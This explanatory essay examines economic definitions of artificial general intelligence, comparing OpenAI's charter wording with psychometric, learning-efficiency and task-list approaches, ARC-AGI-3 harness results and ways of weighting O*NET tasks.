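# Defining artificial general intelligence as the ability to do any economic task humans do

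## What the economic definition says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability, unlike a program that only plays chess. Researchers and companies disagree about exactly what such a system would have to do. Under economic definitions, AGI exists once AI can do most or all of the work that people now do for pay.

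The best-known of these comes from OpenAI, whose April 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Andrej Karpathy, whom Fortune (2025) describes as a founding member of OpenAI, remembers a stricter version. In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that when the company started, AGI meant a system that could do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". He said he had kept to that definition while other people made up new ones.

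Karpathy's version is stricter about scope, since "any" allows no exceptions. A system that beat every worker at two thirds of all paid work but was useless at the rest would meet the charter's definition but not his. His version is more lenient about level, since equalling a human is enough, whereas the charter, read literally, requires a system to do better than people. His is also a recollection of how people talked at a start-up ten years earlier, so nobody should cite it as OpenAI's official wording.

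OpenAI's own wording has varied. The mission statement in its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" in place of the charter's clause about work. Journalists made the same substitution from the start. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the new charter as a wish to make machines smarter than people. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles that give AGI less prominence, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), and OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company is prepared to update its positions as it learns. Because the wording varies, a contract meant to use the charter's definition would do better to quote its eleven words than to refer to "OpenAI's definition".

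### Forerunners

Mark Gubrud used the term before OpenAI existed, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft conference paper about arms races. He feared that a state able to fully automate its weapons production could build up so fast that its rivals would feel pressed to start first. For that argument, it made sense to define the machine by the human labour it could replace. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reproduces his definition in its briefing *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*. Gubrud asked for systems that match the brain's complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The first two conditions concern how the machine works, and only the third appears in OpenAI's charter,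 in civilian form.

Gubrud's paper did not spread the term "artificial general intelligence." According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a purely economic test in 2005. He wanted this "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people who converse with it take it for a human. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that he wrote of "human-level artificial intelligence" rather than AGI. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he says that AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and that progress can be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. He attached a sample of 22 jobs from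 an American job bank, including computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide and small engine repairer. To colleagues who might call the test far too hard, he replied that humans do all of those things, and asked what else they thought "human-level" meant.

In the same article, Nilsson argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach, as they teach an apprentice, to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each occupation. But his scoring rule doesn't require this. Twenty-two machines, each built for one job on the list, would score as well as a single machine that had learned all 22. OpenAI's definition also allows a collection of specialised machines, because it refers to "systems" in the plural.

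### The charter's sentence, word by word

OpenAI did not say how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly autonomous". Patel reminded Karpathy that the first robotaxis drove with a person in the front seat in case something went wrong. Karpathy expects a similar arrangement in call centres, where AI systems would handle 80% of the volume and pass the other 20% to people, who would also supervise teams of five AI systems. Without a threshold, it is unclear whether those AI systems would qualify. Karpathy's own definition omits the condition.

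"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or price, and a machine can beat a person on some of these but not others. A machine translation that arrives in a second, costs a fraction of a penny and has two mistakes on every page beats the human translator on speed and price but not on quality, which the client may care about most. Some definitions do mention price. The survey term "high-level machine intelligence", cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), requires unaided machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than workers.

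It is also unclear which humans the definition refers to. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that because people differ in schooling, culture and available tools, "human level" has no fixed reference point and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. This objection is serious for a theorem but less so for a contract, whose drafters can name a comparison group, such as licensed electricians with five years' experience and their usual tools, though they do have to name one. They also have to recognize that OpenAI's charter compares machines with a whole workforce. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that probably no single person could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. A system that met OpenAI's definition would therefore have a far wider range of abilities than any human.

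"Most" in OpenAI's definition presumably means more than half, but it is unclear whether to measure work by number of workers, by wages or in some other way. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do manual work for $30,000 a year and 40 do desk work for $100,000. An AI system that can do all the desk work and nothing else does most of the work as measured by wages (69%), but not as measured by number of workers (40%). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both the meaning of "most" and the choice of qualifying tasks among the ambiguities in OpenAI's wording.

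*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) disputes that "economically valuable" is an objective standard, arguing that the phrase assumes other kinds of work are worth less. A parent earns nothing for cooking a dinner that a restaurant cook would be paid to make. A definition could count all cooking because a market for it exists, or only the hours that somebody pays for. What counts as valuable also changes with prices. Once software proofreads for almost nothing, employers stop paying much for proofreading, and it no longer counts as valuable work. Unless the definition fixes a reference year, tasks will keep dropping out of it as AI masters them.

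### Tasks and occupations, capability and deployment

The charter's last word, "work", can refer to tasks or to occupations. A task is one unit of work with a recognisable result, such as washing a rack of plates. An occupation is a job that combines many tasks, usually with some coordination and with responsibility for the result. The person who washes dishes in a restaurant also scrapes and stacks them, mops the floor and tells the kitchen when clean bowls are running low. Restaurants still hire people for this job, although machines took over the washing itself long ago.

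Karpathy gave radiology as another example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that the profession would disappear. Karpathy said the number of radiologists is growing, even though software has become very good at recognising what is in the images, because the job is messy and includes dealing with patients. Patel speculated that if machines do 99% of a job, the rest of the work has to wait for the remaining 1%, and the wages of the people who can do it rise until a machine does that too. Such a job would score 99% in a count of automated tasks but zero in a count of fully automated occupations. Counting occupations is also difficult because, as Karpathy pointed out, jobs are bundles of tasks, and society will rebundle them according to what machines can do.

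Capability is what a system can do when given a task under stated conditions, while deployment is its actual use for work in the economy. A supermarket's self-service tills may ring up a full trolley as accurately as any cashier, but if the shop still staffs half its lanes because customers prefer cashiers, it has deployed that capability only in part.

Nilsson saw the difference and chose capability. As MIRI notes, he first required programs to perform the jobs, then decided to "finesse" whether anyone had actually automated them and ask only whether it could be done. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Other definitions require actual economic effects. METR mentions one based on $100 billion in profits, which press reports attributed to OpenAI and Microsoft, and another based on 10% world economic growth. A system sitting unused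 in a laboratory could meet neither. "Outperform" in the charter can be read either way, and the choice of reading can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI, but could not reach an answer under the economic definitions because evidence that machines had replaced labour was lacking. Under a capability reading, the relevant evidence would have been test results.

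### Why people define AGI by work

The definition is popular partly because it avoids disputes about minds. Some people will never accept that a machine truly thinks, so Am I Stronger Yet?'s *Beyond the Turing Test* proposes asking whether it can hold down a job, which those sceptics can answer as well as anyone. The physics blog 4 gravitons makes a more careful case in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*. The post responds to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. The blogger largely accepts that intelligence is a collection of separate capabilities, but argues that AGI still makes sense as a product. "Word processor" is not a scientific category either, yet everyone knows what one is, and word processors transformed the 1960s office without doing everything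 a secretary did. AGI would be a similar product for a much larger bundle of tasks, good enough that people use it instead of hiring someone. This seems right, but it leaves open how large the bundle must be.

The definition also concerns the consequence most people care about. Whether wages fall, who earns the income and how fast a country can arm itself depend much more on what work machines can take over than on whether the machines understand what they are doing. OpenAI included its definition in a promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity, and defining AGI by economic output suits a promise about sharing gains.

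The economic definition also looks measurable. MIRI suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs, setting a vocational exam for each, and counting the passes. For truck drivers, the exam would be the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence. A long list also makes it harder to mistake skill at one task for general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour, but the chess machines that later beat the best players could do nothing else. No system with a single narrow skill could pass all the exams, though a company might try to pass them by combining several hundred such systems. OpenAI's charter includes neither a list of jobs nor exams, so the definition's measurability is still mostly hypothetical.

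### How physical work dropped out

Nilsson's list included roofing and dishwashing, and Gubrud had factories and armies in mind. Most people who now use an economic definition leave out physical work and consider only digital knowledge work, which Karpathy calls "the first concession." METR uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of "non-physical work" at an expert level, including projects that last months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that several forecasters require AGI to do almost all remote cognitive work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework treats a body as adding to a system's generality but not as necessary for it.

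The plainest reason for leaving out physical work is that robots lagged behind software. Karpathy remarked that he can lift things and AI obviously cannot, "but we'll take it". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a rival proposal that tests mental abilities, gives a more principled reason. It leaves out motor skills because it aims to measure the mind and not the quality of its actuators. That reasoning is sound for a test of the mind, but it doesn't justify leaving physical work out of an economic definition, because customers pay for physical work such as roof repairs.

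The concession is large. Karpathy guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work that someone could do from home, though he said he did not know the numbers. He added that even this share comes to a few trillion dollars in the United States. The share of wages may well be higher than his guess, since desk jobs tend to pay more. But if he is anywhere near right, an AI system that did all of that work would still fall far short of "most economically valuable work", and anyone who claimed to have met the charter's definition with knowledge work alone would be using a different definition.

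### The order of the choices

Someone writing the definition into a forecast, contract or law can settle its open questions in an order where each answer narrows the options for the next.

1. Decide whether paid work is the right thing to measure at all, or whether the purpose calls for a measure of mental ability or of speed of learning.
2. List the work that counts: physical or only digital, tasks or whole occupations, in which reference year, and whether "most" goes by headcount, hours or pay.
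3. Set the standard for each item on the list, which means naming the humans for comparison, the quality and cost to beat, and the amount of human supervision allowed. None of this is possible before the list exists, because the right comparison for a paralegal is the wrong one for a roofer.
4. Say whether developers may train a system separately for each task, or whether, as Nilsson wished, it has to be a general system that people can teach.
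5. Choose the test, and who runs it.
6. State whether passing the test is enough, or whether AGI arrives only when the systems are doing the work. The second answer brings in machinery, electricity, employers and regulators, and it can put the date off by years.

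## Choosing between paid work, mental ability and speed of learning as the measure

AGI can be defined by the paid work a system can do, by its mental abilities, or by how quickly it learns. The same system may qualify under one definition but not another. Suppose a company spent ten years training a system, one occupation at a time, until it could do most paid work better than people. The system would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. But if it then needed six more months of training to learn a card game that children pick up in an afternoon, someone who measures intelligence by speed of learning would not call it general.

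### Grades in place of a finishing line

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), proposes grading systems on the way to AGI, as engineers already grade self-driving cars. It places systems on a grid of generality and performance. Generality is either "narrow" (a clearly bounded task or set of tasks) or "general" (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). Performance starts at level zero for ordinary software and rises through five more levels. The examples below are from the paper and date from 2023.

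| Level | Standard to reach | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
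| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple code, but they were only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics, so they were rated Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks is enough, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%. They also describe what a good benchmark would contain but don't propose one. The grid therefore leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make "most", as the charter does.

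One principle behind the grid is to judge a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Morris and colleagues object to the charter's definition because a system produces economic value only when someone uses it, and legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. They accept the ability to replace labour as a test of potential, so their objection applies only if the charter requires deployment.

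"Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts good enough to get its best pictures. It therefore concludes that benchmarks should measure performance as deployed. This example suggests that the principle is hard to apply. Anyone who adopts the grid still has to decide whether to test a system as its makers use it or as its customers do.

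"Levels of AGI" also criticizes OpenAI's charter for leaving out abilities without a well-defined economic value, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, though it allows that book sales or a chief executive's success may reflect these indirectly. The criticism is fair if the aim is to describe intelligence. But someone forecasting wages loses little by ignoring abilities that nobody pays for, and can weight the rest using government figures on how many people do each job and what they earn. The paper's grid of AGI levels has no such weights, but its intermediate steps would let a regulator attach one duty to Competent systems and a heavier one to Expert systems, instead of waiting for a single point at which AGI arrives.

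Morris and colleagues match most earlier definitions of AGI to their Competent level but put the one in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso, two levels higher. That placement is open to doubt, because one natural reading of the charter requires only that a system outperform the typical worker at most paid tasks. A system that did most of those tasks better than 60% of the people who do them for a living would meet that standard but reach only the Competent level.

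In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to the grid having only two columns. As *Defining AI Agents* explains, they replaced the columns with five levels of generality that depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This seems an improvement, because a system that handled law, accounting and programming but nothing else would fit neither of the original columns well.

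Google DeepMind has since begun to fill in the missing list of tasks, using mental abilities rather than jobs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* sets out a taxonomy of human cognition, arguing that existing tests neither cover the full range of abilities nor robustly compare machines with people.

### Ten abilities from psychological testing

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors had already published such a list, with scores, in October 2025. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. They broke each ability into narrower ones and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. Each broad ability counts for 10% of the total score, and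 a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating a short list | 2 | 4 |
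| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or a correction later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and OpenAI has replaced it several times since, so its score of 57% is out of date. The breakdown is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which suggests why such a system would fail at many jobs. A list of occupations would show only that it failed at them.

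Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to favour breadth, so the total doesn't reflect how much each ability matters to employers. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%, even though it would forget every client and correction by the next morning. Few employers would keep on a person like that. A system that could not keep a musical beat would lose marks for something that hardly any employer cares about. Anyone who quotes a total should also quote the lowest of the ten scores.

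A single well-educated adult could in principle meet the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is a clear advantage over the charter. But they say explicitly that they measure "cognitive abilities rather than specialized economically valuable know-how", and they do not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. A well-educated adult cannot rewire a house or audit a pension fund without years of further training, and a system that scored 100% might be unable to do either.

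People who do well on mental tests also tend to learn jobs well, which is a reason to use such tests as the measure. But a machine may pass the same test by a different route, so its score need not predict how well it works. Morris and colleagues similarly warned in 2023 that many traditional psychological tests may not be valid for computers and need evaluation before anyone uses them that way. Those who measure AGI by paid work can avoid this problem by giving the system the job and looking at the result.

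### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, objected to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Skill is only the product of intelligence, on this view, and a developer with enough data can manufacture skill at one task without producing much intelligence. Chollet's full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can generate it. A simplified version looks like this:

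intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

"Priors" are what is built into the system before it starts the task, and "experience" is the data and practice it then gets. "Difficulty of generalising" is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on. Suppose two systems with priors worth 10 units reach the same skill at the same task, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. The first scores 1/20 and the second 1/1,000, so the first is 50 times as intelligent by this measure, although a customer who saw only their finished work could not tell them apart.

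Gaps of this size occur in practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with nearly the same title as Chollet's paper, treats skill-acquisition efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to it.

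A definition based on speed of learning allows for changes in work, unlike a fixed list of jobs. When a new kind of job appears, a system that learns quickly can learn to do it, while one that needed ten years of training for the jobs of 2025 may not be able to. But a fast learner may not have learned anything useful yet. A clever school-leaver could become a surveyor or a nurse, but nobody would hire one for either job without training.

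The best reply from the economic side is that a trained system can be copied. Slow learning would be ruinous in people because every nurse, for example, has to train separately. A developer can train a system once and then run thousands of copies, so even very slow learning costs little per copy. Efficiency of learning therefore hardly affects the economic outcome for work that is much the same everywhere, such as translating manuals. The reply is weaker for work that differs between employers, because each copy has to learn local habits on the job.

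### ARC-AGI-3 and the two Astra scores

The current test of Chollet's idea is a set of small video games called ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experimenting how the game works and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

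The foundation scores a system on each level by counting its moves. It divides the number of moves a human needed by the number the system needed, then squares the result. If the human took 10 moves, a system that took 20 gets 25%, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels are harder and carry more weight. Only moves that affect the game count, so private reasoning does not lower the score.

The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept those that at least two of them solved completely on first sight. Some ordinary people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

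When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was tested on the games that the foundation withholds from the public, using two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories instead of cutting them off.

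OpenAI had argued for this arrangement in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. This was like playing a long game in which a new player takes over at every turn, with only a list of past moves and a few brief notes. When Sol kept its memory, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

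Memory also seems to account for most of the gap in Astra's scores. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still reached 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, well above its best result under the Standard harness. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score under that harness was 62.7%.

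It is less clear which score to use when judging Astra alone. The foundation originally refused to use harnesses in its official results because people can build their own problem-solving ideas into them. It found that one custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The features in the Provider Adapter are different because OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products and did not write them for these games. Human players also remember their plans between moves. So 99.9% looks like a fair measure of what Astra can learn in ordinary use, and it is the score a customer would care about. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, which provides all the necessary information, and it will publish both kinds of score from now on.

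Astra has matched people by the test's own measure. In a run with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings and the real world often has neither. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's earlier post, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which presented the games as making the same demands as real-world tasks.

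Cost would also matter under an economic definition. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The score also covers only part of Chollet's formula, because it includes the experience a system gains within a game but not its vast prior training. The designers try to neutralise that training by making the games unlike anything in it.

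### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026 Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv proposed abandoning human generality as a standard. They argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their blind spots. They consider Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, to be much less bad at chess than other people rather than good at it, since he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write.

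Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both points can be true. The dispute is about what "general" should mean, and a contract can define its trigger without using that word.

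Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also do useful things that humans cannot. They measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. They see no need for one machine to do everything, because a system that concentrates its resources on fewer tasks can usually do those better. This is compatible with an economic definition that counts the combined output of many specialised systems.

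Goldfeder and colleagues call the charter's definition inconsistent, because paid work is only a subset of all tasks and so cannot be general. This is an objection to the label. They also call the definition impossible to assess, because the set of tasks to test keeps growing, but a fixed reference year would solve that problem. Their own definition has a similar difficulty, because somebody has to choose the new tasks used to time a system's learning. Somebody also has to decide which tasks are "important", whereas under the economic definition, what people pay for can at least serve as a guide.

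Their proposal covers work that no human has been able to do. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. A system that did only this kind of work could earn a lot of money and still score close to zero on a list of existing jobs.

### The same evidence under different definitions

In a preprint of June 2026, Aguilera Briones tried to make such disagreements explicit by sorting definitions of AGI into families according to what they count and testing the same claim against each. The claim was that the AI systems of the time were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from sources of 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family that counts superior performance on a chosen set of tasks. It was not established under Levels of AGI, the psychometric definition or Chollet's definition,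 and it was left undecided under the economic family. A further position treats AGI as too empty a term for a yes or no answer.

Aguilera Briones also rated each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on a test for it, whether it treats breadth as essential, whether it is clear about autonomy, whether it names a comparison group, and whether it stays stable over time. OpenAI's charter was rated partial on all five. The performance family was rated low on breadth, autonomy and comparison group, largely because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the humans. It was also the only family under which the answer was yes, which may be because it is so easy to satisfy.

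Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, devised the criteria and assigned these ratings alone, and acknowledges that nobody has yet repeated the scoring independently. The criteria are suited to settling public disputes about whether AGI has arrived, and a forecaster might weigh them differently. Some of the evidence is also dated. For Chollet's approach, the preprint cites a best competition score of 24% on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, and Astra's results would make the preprint's verdict on it harder to reach today. The main finding doesn't depend on the individual ratings, however. These definitions measure different quantities, so better evidence about one need not settle the others.

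### Matching the measure to the purpose

The choice of measure should depend on what will happen when somebody declares the definition met. If a royalty will end, a tax will begin or a forecast about jobs will resolve, paid work is the right measure because it is closest to what the parties care about. A laboratory that wants to know what to fix next would learn more from the ten ability scores. A definition can also combine measures, for instance by requiring a system to do most jobs on a list and to learn a few unfamiliar ones within a set time.

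| Definition | Unit measured | Evidence needed | Users it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter and other economic definitions | Paid tasks or occupations | Results on a fixed list of work against named groups of workers, plus employment data if deployment counts | Forecasters of jobs and wages; parties to commercial contracts |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Cognitive tasks done at a given percentile of skilled adults | A broad set of tests with skilled people as the comparison | Regulators who want duties to rise in steps |
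| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten mental abilities | Psychological tests adapted for machines, with the ten scores shown separately | Researchers looking for a system's weak points |
| Chollet's definition | Skill gained for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience | First attempts at hidden, unfamiliar tasks, with human results and the harness stated | Researchers separating learning from stored skill; employers whose work changes often |
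| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Speed of adapting to important new tasks | Records of how fast a system reaches and passes human level on an agreed set of new tasks | Laboratories choosing what kind of system to build |

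## Listing the tasks that count

Measuring AGI by paid work requires a list of that work. Researchers usually start from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, rather than write their own. O*NET is a free database, sponsored by the US Department of Labor, that helps people look up careers and employers find skilled workers. It lists 1,016 occupations and has detailed data on 923 of them. It wasn't designed to judge machines, and it needs a good deal of adjustment before a contract or forecast can use it as its list of work.

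### From a careers database to a list of work

The O*NET *task statements* table has 18,796 rows, or about 20 for each occupation with data. Each row briefly describes a task from one occupation, such as cleaning deposits from teeth. Workers say whether the task is relevant to their job, rate its importance from 1 to 5, and choose one of seven frequencies, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task is "core" if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its average importance is 3 or higher, and "supplemental" otherwise.

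In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used the database to choose the work for a benchmark. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each. An occupation counted as mostly digital if the language model GPT-4o labeled at least 60% of its tasks digital, with more weight on relevant, important and frequent tasks. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals then wrote 1,320 test tasks based on their own work.

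Each step excludes some work. An occupation whose tasks are 59% digital drops out entirely, including its digital tasks, and so does every occupation in a sector that contributes 4% of GDP. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which only needs a sample, but it would be a poor basis for a definition because "most work" would then mean most of the work in 44 occupations.

### Counting tasks, hours or pay

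A bare list gives a task that millions of cashiers do all day the same weight as one that a few astronomers do twice a year. To say what share of all work a system can do, someone has to add weights:

share of work covered = total weight of the tasks the system can do ÷ total weight of all tasks

weight of a task = people in the occupation × hours each spends on the task × hourly pay

Without the last factor, the formula measures hours. If every task has a weight of 1, it is a plain count.

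Many researchers have used the importance ratings instead, mostly because they are available. These ratings are a poor guide to how long tasks take. Barbers rate both sterilising their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but they surely spend far longer cutting hair. A professor may spend much of the week on emails that hardly matter to the job. Researchers also have to decide how much more weight to give a 5 than a 4. *Working with AI* (2025), which mapped chatbot conversations onto occupations, made the weights rise exponentially with the rating, on the grounds that a five-point scale gives similar ratings to tasks of very different importance.

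The choice of how to weight tasks makes a large difference. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) looked at which occupations are "exposed" to AI, meaning that a language model could save workers a lot of time on their tasks. They compared the usual weighting, which counts a supplemental task half as much as a core one, with weighting by their own estimates of the time workers spend on each task.

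| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of working time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

A massage therapist has many small tasks that AI could help with, such as keeping treatment records, but spends most of the day giving massages. An actuary spends most of the day on calculations, though several of the job's tasks involve talking to people. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weighted tasks by time, it replaced 11 of the 25 occupations on the list of those most exposed to AI. Nine of the 11 that left the list were clerical or customer service jobs, and the replacements included statisticians and economists.

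The hours in these comparisons are estimates, since O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which of two tasks takes longer, for every pair of tasks in an occupation. They then solved for durations that fitted both the resulting ranking and a seven-hour day, though for 64% of occupations they had to drop part of the ranking to get a solution. As a check, they asked workers in five occupations, only ten or eleven in each, to rank their own tasks. The workers' rankings agreed moderately well with the model's (correlations of 0.50 to 0.66). These results are enough to show that weights matter, but they are weak evidence for setting a royalty payment.

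Official wage figures are published by occupation, not by task, so a measure based on pay counts an hour a surgeon spends on forms as much as an hour of surgery. Wages are also easy to count twice, once when choosing weights and again when valuing the output. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) avoids the double counting by weighting GDPval's occupations by their sector's share of GDP and by employment, and using wages only to value each task.

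For a forecast about jobs, weighting tasks by hours worked is better than weighting them by pay, since an hour of dishwashing is as much employment as an hour of legal work. Weighting by pay suits a commercial contract, where the parties care about revenue. A plain count of tasks suits neither purpose because it ignores both hours and pay.

### What the list leaves out

The database describes occupations, so a definition based on it leaves out the unpaid work a machine might do at home, even if that work transformed people's lives there.

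The database also misses duties that nobody writes down. A school secretary may know which parent to phone first and which teacher never reads email, and the head would soon notice if a replacement didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided only seven hours of an eight-hour day among the listed tasks, partly to leave room for tasks missing from the database. Benchmarks leave out more of this work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval excludes tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. Its instructions also supply all the context, whereas people in real jobs often have to work out what needs doing. A system could therefore do every task in such a database or benchmark and still be unable to do the whole job.

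O*NET is slow to add new work to its list. The database comes out quarterly, but each release updates only part of it. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, release 29.0 added or updated task ratings for 80 occupations, fewer than a tenth of the total. When the programme asked to continue collecting data after November 2021, its *Supporting Statement A* made updates to old, new and changing occupations "subject to annual budget levels".

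### Automation changes the list

A more serious objection is that no list of valuable work can stay valid, because machines change which work is valuable. Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues that if a technology outperforms people at most of the work that is valuable, that work will become less valuable. People will mostly give it up and find something else to do, as they did when they left farming for jobs such as management consulting and rheumatology. He thinks it is preposterous to claim that any technology would outperform people at work they invented in response to it.

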